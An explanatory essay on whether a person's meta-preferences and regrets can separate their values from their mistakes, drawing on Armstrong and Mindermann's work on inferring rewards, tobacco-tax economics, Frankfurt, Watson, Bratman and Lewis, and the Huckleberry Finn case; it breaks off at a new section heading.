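# Using a person's own meta-preferences and regrets to separate their values from their mistakes

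## Why choices alone cannot show which of them were mistakes

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, or about how to combine them. Someone who craves cigarettes and wishes the craving would go away has one. Philosophers, economists and researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to get AI systems to act as people want) have proposed using meta-preferences and regret to separate the choices that express a person's values from those that are mistakes. Anyone who acts on other people's behalf by watching what they do needs some way to make this separation, whether it's a government setting a tobacco tax or a company training an AI model on which of two answers people pick.

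Economists assume by default that people choose what they prefer, a principle called revealed preference. In Caltech's *Mistakes and rethinking behavioral economics*, the economist Kirby Nielsen gives the example of a shopper who picks apples instead of oranges and so, on this view, prefers apples. Nielsen says it sounds crazy to tell that shopper that they really like oranges more and just made a mistake.

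Suppose someone buys a packet of cigarettes every day and says every evening that they should not have. Perhaps they value smoking, and the evening remark is a passing mood or something they say to please their family. Perhaps they value being a non-smoker and fail at it every day. Their purchases are consistent with both explanations, and another year of the same purchases would be too.

Such smokers are common. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues, 2017) analysed a 2014 US survey that asked 1,331 smokers whether they would start smoking if they had it to do over again. Of these, 71.5% said no, about 21% did not know, and about 8% said yes. Yet 61.8% of the sample had not tried to quit in the past year, although just 13.4% had no desire to quit.

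### Planners and rewards

A standard way to state the problem comes from a 2018 conference paper by Sören Mindermann, then at the University of Toronto, and Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into two parts. The reward, R, is a function that says how good each outcome is for the person. The planner, p, is the procedure, rational or not, that turns a reward into behaviour, and all of the person's skill, sloppiness and bias sits in it. The behaviour that comes out is the policy, π, which lists what the person does in every possible situation:

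p(R) = π

An observer sees π at best, and wants to know R. The trouble is that many pairs of planner and reward yield the same π. Suppose R gives +1 to buying the cigarettes and 0 to walking past the shop. A rational planner picks the action with the highest reward, so the person buys. Now reverse the sign, so that buying is worth −1, and swap in an anti-rational planner, which always picks the action with the lowest reward. The person buys again. In general, if −p is the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative, then

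−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

and the two minus signs cancel. One of these smokers gets what they want every day and the other harms themselves with perfect efficiency, and their receipts are identical. Other pairs fit too.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Buying is good | Every packet is a good choice |
| Fully anti-rational | Buying is bad | Every packet is a mistake |
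| Ignores the reward and simply produces the observed behaviour | Zero for everything | The smoker values nothing |
| Mostly rational, but weak against cravings | Health matters more than smoking | Many packets are mistakes |

Nobody believes the smoker is anti-rational, but the purchases do not count against that reading, so people must dismiss it for some other reason. More observation would not help, because Mindermann and Armstrong assume an observer who already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Any reward is compatible with that policy, given a suitable planner.

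This problem goes beyond an ambiguity that economists and computer scientists already knew about. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields that infer rewards from sequences of choices, one in economics and one in machine learning, and finds that researchers in both struggle because several rewards can explain the same behaviour. But they mostly assume that the person is maximising something. Under that assumption, some of the ambiguity is harmless (doubling every reward changes no choice), and some of it disappears after observing the person in enough different environments. Without that assumption, the ambiguity is no longer harmless, and observing more environments no longer removes it.

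One objection is that the whole framework depends on something that may not exist. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a 2017 post on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong describes a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses a different button. The switch could be coercive brain surgery that overrides the agent's real goal, a release from tiresome social obligations, or a change in what gives the agent pleasure. The agent's complete program does not show which it is. A commenter replied that a retractable pen also behaves differently after someone presses a button, and nobody asks what the pen values. Armstrong answered that many human values, especially unexamined ones, are like this agent's in that random considerations sway them and it is unclear whether those considerations matter. The commenter is surely right about pens, but people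 who set tobacco taxes still have to consider what smokers value.

### What the ambiguity costs

Economists ran into this problem with real data when they studied tobacco taxes. Gruber and Köszegi's *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001) compared two models of a smoker. In the "rational addiction" model, smokers know that today's cigarette will strengthen tomorrow's craving, and they smoke because the pleasure outweighs all the downsides. In the rival model, smokers are time-inconsistent, meaning they make plans that they later fail to keep. The paper found that in US states, smoking fell after a legislature passed a tax rise but before it took effect. So smokers do look ahead, but both models predict that, and their predictions were too similar for the data to show which model was right.

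The models imply different taxes. If smokers are rational, the tax should cover only the harm they do to others. If they are time-inconsistent, it should also cover the harm they do to themselves, which Gruber and Köszegi put at around $30 a packet, about 100 times the estimated harm to others. Even for modest time-inconsistency, the best tax in their simulations was at least a dollar a packet higher. *Anti-smoking policies and smoker well-being* (2015), an article in the journal *Fiscal Studies*, makes the same point about price rises in general and notes that a small group of studies had turned to smokers' own reports of their well-being instead of their purchases.

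Experiments can sometimes do better than watching. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates. Suppose the user registers a real success as a success with probability u, and misreads a real failure as a success with probability v. An option whose true success rate is μ then seems to succeed at the rate

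ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

An unbiased user who starts with the same beliefs, in a world where the true rate is ν, makes the same choices with the same probabilities. Someone who sees just the choices can only guess which user they are watching. Confirmation bias, the habit of discounting bad news about an option a person already favours, is easier to detect. If the observer makes the favoured option fail enough times in a row, the unbiased user abandons it while the biased user keeps choosing it.

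That is a real gain, but the proof assumes that both users want successes. A smoker who sticks with one brand through a run of stale packets may be ignoring the evidence, or may not care about freshness. The test can detect an error in someone's beliefs only once somebody has determined what that person wants.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

The 2018 paper takes its title from its finding that Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits, fails here. Scientists use the razor to reject contrived hypotheses, and the anti-rational smoker may seem to be one. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

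Their argument has two parts. First, putting a minus sign in front of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the program, so the sensible account of a person is about as simple as its mirror image, in which the person wants the exact opposite. Second, some absurd accounts are simpler than the sensible one. An account on which the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do needs little more than a description of the behaviour, and it implies that nobody has ever made a mistake. A believable account needs a longer program because it has to specify how strong each bias is, in whom and when. In the anchoring bias, for instance, an irrelevant number such as the last digits of someone's social security number shifts what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

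The second part is weaker than the first. Nobody has a formal definition of a "sensible" account, so Mindermann and Armstrong argue informally that such an account is complex, and label the claim a conjecture. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, and one can design a language in which the right answer is short. But the mirror-image result needs only a language that can express a double negation briefly, and it is enough to reject the proposal, since a method that cannot tell what someone wants from its opposite is of little use. The longer version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) considers other measures, including ones that penalise slow programs, and finds that similar tricks defeat them.

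The paper expresses the cost of a wrong guess as "regret", which in machine learning is a technical term. For a policy π and a reward R it is the gap

Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R)

where V\*(R) is the reward that the best possible policy would be expected to earn and V(π, R) is what π is expected to earn. Without some assumption about the planner, an AI system that maximises its best guess at R cannot rule out a regret at least half as large as the worst possible. Human regret is something else, namely the feeling or statement that one should have chosen otherwise. The two can come apart completely. If buying cigarettes is worth +1 to the smoker, their machine-learning regret is zero however bitterly they complain in the evening, and if it is worth −1, they run up a regret of 1 a day even if they never give it a thought. The same goes for the "no-regret" learner in Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and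 colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, which is a model of a person who chooses badly at first and improves with practice. Such a person may feel any amount of remorse.

### Normative assumptions

Something other than data and simplicity has to rule out the absurd accounts. In *Normative assumptions: regret* (2017), Armstrong calls this a normative assumption, meaning a rule that picks between planner and reward pairs that predict the same behaviour. Nobody can therefore learn the rule from behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong connect this with David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

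Everyone who infers preferences uses such a rule, whether or not they say so. Revealed preference is one. In AI training, developers often assume that people choose the better answer most of the time and make random mistakes at one fixed rate. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that this is inadequate because human errors are systematic and depend on context. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume instead that the person gets closer to optimal over time. Both approaches may well be improvements, but each replaces one normative assumption with another.

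The economists Kőszegi and Rabin argue in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) that choices alone could not reveal well-being even with unlimited data. A woman might take candy whenever she has both candy and an apple, yet be happier if she had only the apple, because the candy tempts her. She might never ask anyone to remove the candy, since asking would mean admitting that she is weak. None of her choices would then show that she is better off without it.

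The same paper also gives reason for hope, because it shows that one modest assumption can let an observer infer both preferences and errors from choices. Almost anyone would assume that how much a person likes money does not depend on how a coin has landed. Suppose someone accepts worse stakes in order to bet on tails after three heads, and on heads after three tails. Given the assumption, those bets reveal a false belief that the other side is "due". An observer who knows about this mistake can correct for it and work out what the person likes in less obvious cases. The cigarette case is harder because no assumption about smoking is as uncontroversial as the one about coins.

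### Looking inside

The smoker's thoughts might show whether smoking is a mistake. The longer version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* uses a poker example to show how far this idea works and where it fails. Alice is playing against Bob and calls with a full house, which beats anything he could have except four tens. She may want the money and expect to win because she has worked out the odds. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win big, and expect to lose because she has read his confident manner as a sign of the four tens. She makes the same call in both cases, even though the two rewards are exact opposites.

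Suppose we could read the procedure in Alice's mind. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she wants Bob. The procedure would give us evidence about her values that her call alone does not. But this works only if the part we label "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and the brain doesn't supply those labels itself.

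Even perfect labels would leave a further difficulty in the smoker's case. Suppose a scanner correctly detects a craving for cigarettes in the morning and disgust at them in the evening. Someone still has to decide whether the disgust is the person's verdict on the craving, since in the morning the smoker may think the evening's guilt is just as silly. Kőszegi and Rabin point out more generally that conclusions from brain scans, happiness surveys or smiles rest on assumptions that choices cannot confirm.

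### Letting the person judge

One candidate for the missing rule is to count a choice as a mistake if the person who made it considers it one. This is more attractive than a rule that an economist or an AI company might write, because the standard comes from the person whose life it is. It also resembles what people already do. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong proposes assuming that feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about reward, and he applies this to the example of someone who receives a gift and says whether they are happy with it.

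A thought experiment in Armstrong's follow-up post, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017), suggests how much such judgements can add. In the first case, people in a quiet university room offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. In the second, the seller gets the same increase by complimenting them. In the third, the seller also compliments them, but the exchange will be broadcast to the world. The behaviour is the same in all three cases, but Armstrong would call the first a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second somewhere in between, because people do not think random numbers matter to them but do think their public standing does. This is his own intuition and he cites no experiment, but it is hard to disagree with him about the random numbers.

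"The person's own judgement" can mean several things, however. The smoker may regret an outcome, such as a cough or the money spent. That regret is evidence about their reward but not yet about their planner, since a sensible decision can turn out badly. The smoker may instead regret the choice itself. People who say "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it", Armstrong's example in *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, are describing themselves as partly irrational. It also matters which choice they regret. Nayak and colleagues analysed a question about starting to smoke, and a smoker could wish they had never started but still think that, given the addiction, buying today's packet was reasonable.

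People can also judge the desire itself. Endorsement is a person's approval of one of their own preferences, and disapproval is negative endorsement. A smoker who hates their craving disapproves of it even on a day when they buy no cigarettes and so have no choice to regret. Finally, people have preferences about how to decide, such as never buying cigarettes after a drink. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people in a laboratory which general rules they wanted their decisions to satisfy, and many wanted to follow the standard rules of rational choice. Endorsements and preferences about how to decide are both meta-preferences. Armstrong concedes in *Preferences over non-rewards* that preferences about preferences do not fit neatly into the planner and reward model, which represents what someone wants and how they pursue it, but not what they think of either.

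Any scheme built on these judgements faces two problems, the first of which is regress. If the evening's judgement corrects the morning's purchase, the evening's judgement may itself need correcting, and the judgement that corrects it would seem to need checking too. Armstrong meets this problem in *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* when he considers using a database of labelled examples to train a system to discount people's lies and biases. People supply the labels, so using the database amounts to asking humans again, one level up.

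The second test is bias. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that people's statements about their own values shift with the order of the questions, that some people change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. They conclude that we cannot simply adopt a person's assessment of their own rationality. Smokers' reported regret also seems to depend on how researchers ask about it. Earlier US surveys found rates of 91% and 85%, against 71.5% in 2014, and Nayak and colleagues suspect that part of the gap comes from the answer scale and the switch from telephone to web. A scheme that lets smokers decide which packets were mistakes therefore needs a rule for where the checking stops and what happens if the final judgement is also a mistake.

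## The unwilling addict: philosophers on desires about desires

Philosophers have argued for half a century about what gives one of a person's desires more authority than another. Much of the argument goes back to Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt was trying to explain free will, not to separate values from mistakes, but his explanation required him to say when a desire that moves someone counts as their own.

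### Three addicts

Frankfurt's main example is the unwilling addict, a man who hates being addicted to a drug. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. He tries everything he can think of to overcome the craving, and he always fails.

In Frankfurt's account, a first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. He uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act. A second-order volition is a second-order desire for a certain desire to be one's will.

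A doctor who treats addicts might think he would help them more if he knew what the craving was like, and so want to want the drug. But he doesn't want to take it, and might even arrange things so that he couldn't. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, which is why the two need separate names. The unwilling addict, by contrast, cares which desire he acts on. In Frankfurt's terms, he "identifies" with the desire to refrain, which makes it more truly his own, and withdraws from the craving. He can therefore meaningfully say that the force driving him to the drug is not his own, even though the craving is in his own head.

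Frankfurt adds two more addicts with the same physical condition. One is a "wanton", his word for a creature with no second-order volitions. The wanton addict may be torn between taking the drug and refraining, and he may plan cleverly how to get it, but he has no view about which desire should move him to act. Frankfurt counts all animals and very young children as wantons. The other is a willing addict, who is delighted with his condition and would do what he could to restore the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thinks this man takes the drug of his own free will, even though he could not have stopped.

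The three addicts would look identical to anyone who only counted doses. They differ in what else they do, since the unwilling addict looks for a cure and the willing one would avoid it. But looking for a cure is also behaviour, so Mindermann and Armstrong's result applies to it too. Frankfurt offers an idea of what to look for behind the behaviour.

He did not claim that a second-order volition makes the person right. He says in a footnote that people can be capricious and irresponsible in forming such volitions, and that they need not have any moral view of the desire in question. The unwilling addict's volition shows which desire he wants to act on, but he may never have thought hard about why.

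### Preferences among preferences

The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey formalized the idea in *Preference among Preferences* (1974). It depends on what sort of thing a person can prefer. Economists commonly think of preferences as rankings of bundles of goods, and a preference is not a good that could go in a bundle. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), think of them as rankings of propositions, meaning things that could be true or false. "I prefer abstaining to smoking" is a proposition, so a person can rank it like any other.

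Write S for smoking today, ¬S for not smoking, and A ≻ B for "the person prefers A to B". A smoker who wishes they were different then has two preferences:

S ≻ ¬S

(¬S ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ ¬S)

The first line means that the smoker prefers to smoke. The second means that they would prefer to be someone who preferred not to. The two lines don't contradict each other. Logicians assume that nobody strictly prefers A to B and B to A at once, and the smoker doesn't, because their second preference is about the first rather than about smoking. The brackets can nest to any depth, so a third line could express a preference about the second preference.

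A smoker can consistently prefer to smoke and prefer not to want to, but only if they care about something besides today's cigarette, such as the misery of craving. Suppose that, with the craving present, smoking today is worth 5 to them and abstaining is worth 3, and that they always do what they prefer. If losing the craving would change nothing except that they abstained, the day without it would be worth 3, so they should be glad of the craving because it leads them to the outcome they rank higher. But if being free of the misery of craving adds 4, a day without craving or cigarettes is worth 7, and they have reason to wish the craving away.

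But on those numbers, smoking today's cigarette is not a mistake. Given the craving, smoking still beats abstaining by 5 to 3, and the second-order preference is a reason to get rid of the craving, for instance by joining a clinic. *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) argues more generally that a preference about preferences bears on an action only so far as the action helps to change or maintain the person's first-order preferences, and so does not bear on actions with ordinary ends.

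The rule fits the smoker in the example better than it fits Frankfurt's addict. The smoker wants to be rid of a desire, whereas the addict wants his existing desire to abstain to override his craving today, so taking today's dose goes against his second-order volition. A scheme that records only that somebody "disapproves of the craving" would treat the two alike, though only the addict thinks he is doing the wrong thing.

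### Watson's objection

Jeffrey's notation can state a conflict between levels, but nothing in it gives the higher level priority. Frankfurt's account is supposed to do that, but the philosopher Gary Watson argued in *Free Agency* (1975) that it does not. Watson starts from Frankfurt's use of second-order volitions to explain why one of the addict's two desires is more his own than the other.

Watson points out that a second-order volition is itself a desire. The unwilling addict already has a desire for the drug and a desire to refrain, and his second-order volition is a third. To add another desire, in Watson's words, "is just to increase the number of contenders". Having two desires against one does not by itself give the desire to refrain authority, because if numbers were enough, the craving could gain authority from more desires on its side.

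Perhaps the third desire is special because it is about the other two. Frankfurt thinks that a wanton addict, who doesn't care which first-order desire wins, has no stake in the outcome. Watson asks whether someone could also be a wanton about their second-order volitions. Such an addict would want the craving to lose but not care whether that want prevails. It is hard to see why this indifference would be any better than the first kind. If the addict needs a third-order volition to remedy it, the same question arises about that volition.

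A smoker might feel guilty every evening and think every morning that the guilt was silly. If the highest-level judgment always takes priority, the morning's judgment stands only until the evening, when the smoker disapproves of it too, so the result depends on which judgment came last.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He admitted in his essay that there is no theoretical limit to the series of higher and higher desires, and that common sense and "a saving fatigue" usually keep people from continuing it. He also thought that someone who refused to identify with any desire until they had formed a higher one would be destroyed as a person.

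### Places to stop

Frankfurt replies that a person can end this series of higher-order desires without cutting it off arbitrarily, by making a decisive commitment. For example, a man may want, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If someone asks whether he wants to want this, he can properly answer that the question does not arise, because his commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels at once.

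Watson calls this reply either lame or damaging. If "decisive" only means that the man refuses to go any higher, the stopping point is still arbitrary. If the commitment itself has some special power, the account depends on the commitment rather than on the levels of desire. People can commit themselves directly to a course of action without forming a desire about their desires, and Watson thinks they normally do. Someone deciding how to live asks which course is most worth taking, and seldom asks which of their desires they would like to be moved by.

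Frankfurt returned to the problem in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), where he compares a person reflecting on their desires to someone checking a sum. They could check it again, and then check that check, but at some point they stop because they are confident that further checking would give the same answer, which is not an arbitrary reason to stop. Similarly, a person is wholehearted about a desire when they are not divided about it and expect that more reflection would not change their mind.

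This is an improvement, because the person now predicts what asking further would turn up instead of refusing to ask. But the comparison assumes that the question "which desire is mine?", like a sum, has a right answer whether or not anyone checks it. A person can also be confident for bad reasons. Fanatics are wholehearted, and so are people who have never met an argument against what they want. The account also gives no answer for people who are badly torn. Frankfurt had already conceded in 1971 that someone with an unresolved conflict among their second-order desires may have no second-order volition.

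Watson's own answer is that the authority comes from judging something good, which is a different kind of state from wanting it, and not from a higher level of desire. A mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath sees no value in its drowning, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. A squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash the racquet into his opponent's face sees no value in the injury. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends they would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making up a good and defensible life. These value judgements are mostly about what to do, so they are first-order. A person who judges an action best will usually want to be moved by the desire to do it, and this second-order volition follows from the judgement and gets its authority from it.

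He also argues that the questioning has an end. People can reject any of their values, but only on the basis of others that they keep, so someone who rejected all of them would have no basis left for rejecting anything. This convincingly shows that some values have to stay in place while a person examines the rest, but it doesn't show which ones. Two people who began by holding different values fixed could end up with very different values.

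The phrase about the cool moment also matters a great deal. Watson describes desires that colour a person's judgement, so that the thing wanted looks good only while it is wanted. We can recognise such a desire because the person judges otherwise both before and after it. A smoker who thinks smoking is worth it only during a craving fits the description, and Watson would have us discount that judgement.

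Watson thinks that guilt, like appetite, can be independent of a person's values. Someone brought up to believe that divorce is wicked may go on feeling guilty at the thought of it while seeing no reason at all to stay married. Watson says that this guilt comes from upbringing alone and is no more a part of what the person values than hunger is, even though it is expressed in moral terms. So the smoker's evening disgust might be a considered judgement, or it might be an old reflex picked up from a disapproving parent. Watson admits that the difference is hard to explain informatively and will not be easy to draw in terms of behaviour. In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987) he also conceded, against his earlier theory, that people sometimes throw themselves completely into something that they do not judge to be best, because it is fun.

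According to *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), the philosopher Michael Bratman developed both Frankfurt's idea and Watson's. Bratman places the authority in plans. In *A Desire of One's Own* (2003) and other papers, he argues that judgements about what is good leave too much open. A person may think that a life devoted to family and one devoted to work would both be good, and still have to choose between them. A policy, meaning a lasting general intention, settles the choice. Bratman calls a policy self-governing when it is about which desires to count as reasons when deciding what to do. A smoker might have a policy of giving cravings no weight when planning the day, and still have that policy on days when they fail to follow it.

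Bratman thinks such a policy represents the person's own standpoint because it connects what they intend on Monday with what they do on Friday, not because of its level. Such connections are a large part of what makes someone the same person over time. He adds that the person must be satisfied with the policy, meaning that it does not conflict with their other policies of the same kind. This settles the smoker's conflict between morning and evening better than siding with the most recent desire, since a policy that has lasted for years should count for more than a mood. But a long-standing policy can still be a bad one. A man may have had a policy of ignoring his own tiredness since he was nineteen, and it may be ruining his life. The theory also has trouble with someone who has just had a change of heart, because their new policy has no history yet, while the old one does.

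### Desiring to desire

David Lewis revived second-order desires for a different purpose, to define what it is for something to be a value using only facts about psychology. *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, says that something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. Lewis lists several things this definition leaves to be filled in, including what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

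He answers that valuing something is desiring to desire it. Valuing differs from simply desiring, because an addict can desire a drugged daze without valuing it. The ideal conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. To find out whether a life without cigarettes is a value for the smoker, one would ask whether they would want to want it after imagining both it and the alternative as vividly and completely as anyone could.

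Lewis's conditions allow that a person's present second-order desires may be wrong, which Frankfurt's levels and Bratman's policies do not. A smoker who wants to want to quit only because they have a false picture of life without cigarettes may lose that wish once they know better what that life is like. But Watson's question still applies to the smoker we imagine with this better knowledge. If they want to want to quit, but wish they didn't have that second-order desire, Lewis's definition counts the second-order desire and leaves out the third-order one, and it is not obvious why.

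The philosopher Michael Smith raises the further difficulty that judgements of value vary separately in certainty and importance. People can be fairly sure that something has a little value and only suspect that something else has a great deal. Desiring to desire something also involves two strengths, that of the second-order desire and that of the first-order desire it is about. One could match the first to certainty and the second to importance, but Smith sees no reason to prefer that to the reverse. This is also a practical problem for anyone trying to infer values from the strength of people's wishes about themselves. A very strong wish to be a non-smoker could mean that the smoker thinks it matters enormously, or only that they have no doubt that it matters.

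Lewis was uneasy about a different consequence. If values depend on our dispositions, different dispositions would seem to have made different things valuable. He says his theory does not quite imply this, but "it comes too close for comfort".

Someone else could also have shaped those dispositions on purpose. Lecture notes on Frankfurt from MIT OpenCourseWare class a person who acts on a desire planted by a hypnotist with the kleptomaniac, as lacking free will. This classification works if the hypnotist plants only a craving, which the person can still object to, but a more thorough hypnotist would plant the second-order volition too. In the introduction to his anthology *Free Will*, Watson (1982) asks about the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people from before birth to love their place in it. They might well have second-order volitions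 and act on them every day. Watson concludes that brainwashing needs a different treatment from compulsion, and he notes that the problem applies equally to his own account.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they get close to the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience starts to torment him. He picked up his principles in rural Missouri, where slaves are property, without anyone having to brainwash him. He realizes that he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. When Jim talks of stealing his own children out of slavery, Huck is horrified. He decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and at once feels "light as a feather".

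Huck sets off. Jim calls after him that he is the best friend Jim has ever had, and Huck feels sick. Two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words out, and says "He's white".

Bennett (1974) points out in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in. Huck can't answer the arguments of his conscience, and he has only his feelings to set against them. He never thinks that friendship gives Jim a claim on him, or that nobody can own a person. When he doesn't turn Jim in, he thinks he has been weak and done wrong.

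By almost any test in the debate so far, Huck's authentic side is the morally wrong one. He wants his conscience to win out over his sympathy for Jim, so on Frankfurt's account the sympathy looks like the alien force. In calm moments he would state the pro-slavery principles of Missouri, so on Watson's account those principles are a good candidate for his values. If asked which of his choices was a mistake, he would say lying to the slave hunters. Someone who tried to help Huck by correcting what he considers his mistakes would therefore help him send Jim back to slavery.

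The case also casts doubt on the intuition that made the unwilling addict so persuasive. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Joshua Knobe (2024) describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes that she didn't. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. Knobe compares her case with a reversed version and reaches the conclusion stated in his title. Most readers already believe that Sandra would be better off without heroin, just as they believe that Jim should go free. They may be siding with whichever desire they approve of, largely regardless of whether it is first-order or second-order.

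One reply is that Huck was merely lucky that a kind feeling pushed him the right way. James Montmarquet similarly argues that Huck deserves no praise, because he did not act on a belief that he ought to help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this argument and defends Bennett's suggestion that Huck's failure was praiseworthy as well as right. Nomy Arpaly goes further in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), arguing that Huck, after so long on the raft with Jim, has come to see him as a human being like himself. On her account, Huck is responding to what makes it wrong to betray Jim, though he could not put this into words and would deny it.

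Arpaly thinks the same can happen where morality is not involved. In *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000) she describes Emily, who has always judged that she should get a doctorate in chemistry. Once in the programme, Emily grows restless and sad. Her own desires and beliefs give her good reasons not to be there, and her feelings are responding to those reasons, though she has never put them together. If she walks out one day, she will call it a lapse, but Arpaly thinks it would be more rational than staying. This example is harder to dismiss than Huck's as a guide to what people want, because Emily's judgement is wrong by the standard of her own desires rather than the reader's morality.

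We should not conclude that people ought to trust their feelings over their principles. Bennett's second case is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler told his generals that the strong man keeps his human sympathies and acts against them, and he spoke of the murder of the Jews as a burden he had to bear. His doctor reported that he suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions. Like Huck, Himmler felt a conflict between his conscience and his revulsion, and he followed his conscience.

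Himmler is also a problem for the hope that people would judge rightly if they knew more about what they were judging. Huck might well change his mind if he thought about slavery for longer, since Bennett portrays him as someone who will not reason in the abstract and cannot imagine revising the only morality he knows. But Himmler, in his speech, appeals to what his listeners know about hundreds of corpses lying side by side. He had a vivid picture of what his principles led to, and he still held them.

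Bennett recommends letting principles and sympathies check each other. Experience can make a principle impossible to hold, as the First World War did for the poet Wilfred Owen, who went from enthusiastic soldier to near-pacifist. Principles, in turn, can keep people from acting badly on days when they feel mean or indifferent. Bennett thinks neither should always override the other. In his view, it was right to fight in the Second World War, and someone sickened by a particular incident in it should not have become a pacifist because of that feeling. He can't call his own morality bad, since to accept a principle is to think it right. But he is sure he could change it in ways he would later be glad of, so he tries to keep it open to revision.

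That is a meta-preference, and Huck lacks it. Back on the raft he feels low because he believes he has done wrong, but he decides he would feel just as bad if he had turned Jim in. Since he expects to regret either choice, he gives up on right and wrong and resolves to do whatever comes handiest.

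## Regret as evidence of what a person wanted

Huck expects to feel bad whatever he chooses, so his regret doesn't help him decide. Most people regret some things and not others, and their friends learn a lot about them from which things they regret. In 2017, Armstrong tried to work out how much an observer could learn this way without knowing in advance how rational the person is. His post on regret in the *Normative assumptions* series uses an example small enough to solve completely, in which someone receives a present and says whether they are happy with it.

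### The sword and the iPhone

The person receives either a sword (s) or an iPhone (i), each with 50% probability. They then say either h, "I'm happy with my gift", or ¬h, "I'm unhappy with my gift". Armstrong starts by treating these sentences as meaningless sounds that the person may like or dislike making. An observer who took them as sincere from the start would be assuming what is in question.

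The person's reward has four parts:

R = α·R(s − i) + β·R(h − ¬h) + γ·R(h − ¬h | s) + δ·R(h − ¬h | i)

Each term on the right compares two things, so R(s − i) is the extra reward from getting the sword instead of the phone. If we set each of these comparisons to one unit, the constants alone determine the size of each term, and any constant can be negative.

- α is how much more the person values the sword than the phone.
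- β is how much they like saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whatever they got.
- γ is how much more they like saying it if they got the sword.
- δ is how much more they like saying it if they got the phone.

After the sword, then, saying "happy" is worth β + γ more than saying "unhappy", and after the phone it is worth β + δ more. Suppose the person says "happy" after the sword and "unhappy" after the phone. A rational planner picks whichever sentence is worth more, so β + γ must be at least zero and β + δ at most zero:

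γ ≥ −β ≥ δ

An anti-rational planner picks whichever sentence is worth less, which reverses both signs:

γ ≤ −β ≤ δ

A person with a mild taste for sounding cheerful might have β = 1. If γ = 0 and δ = −3, saying "happy" is worth 1 after the sword and −2 after the phone, so a rational person would say it only after the sword, as this person does. If γ = −3 and δ = 0, saying "happy" is worth −2 after the sword and 1 after the phone, and an anti-rational person would say exactly the same things.

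Neither condition involves α. The person did not choose the gift, so nothing they did depends on how much they wanted it. Even if they are rational, they could want the phone badly and still complain about it because they enjoy complaining. Treating the complaint as evidence that they wanted the sword therefore requires another assumption.

Armstrong explicitly assumes that regret is truthful about reward. In this case, the assumption implies α ≥ 0, so the person values the sword at least as much as the phone. That seems to be the right answer, but the assumption doesn't rule out either planner. Under the anti-rational planner, the person wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but fails to lie every time.

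The rule does not exclude this character because it constrains only one of the four constants. Reversing the signs of all four constants for an honest sword-lover gives a character who wants the phone, which the rule excludes. But because the gift was random, reversing only the three constants about speech and leaving α unchanged gives a character who still fits everything the person said.

The regret rule works differently from ordinary evidence. Suppose an observer thinks the person is equally likely to want the sword or the phone. If both accounts predict the complaint equally well, hearing it should leave the odds at 50:50, but the regret rule moves them, perhaps to 90:10 for the sword. Because no observation can justify that change, Armstrong regards the rule as part of the definition of the person's reward, not as a way to discover an existing one. One reader objected that this seems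 to assume there are no independent moral facts. Someone who believes in such facts could accept the rest of the post but think the regret rule could be false. Armstrong instead assesses the rule by whether we judge it to be a good definition, which adds another human judgement at the first step.

### Trying to get the sword

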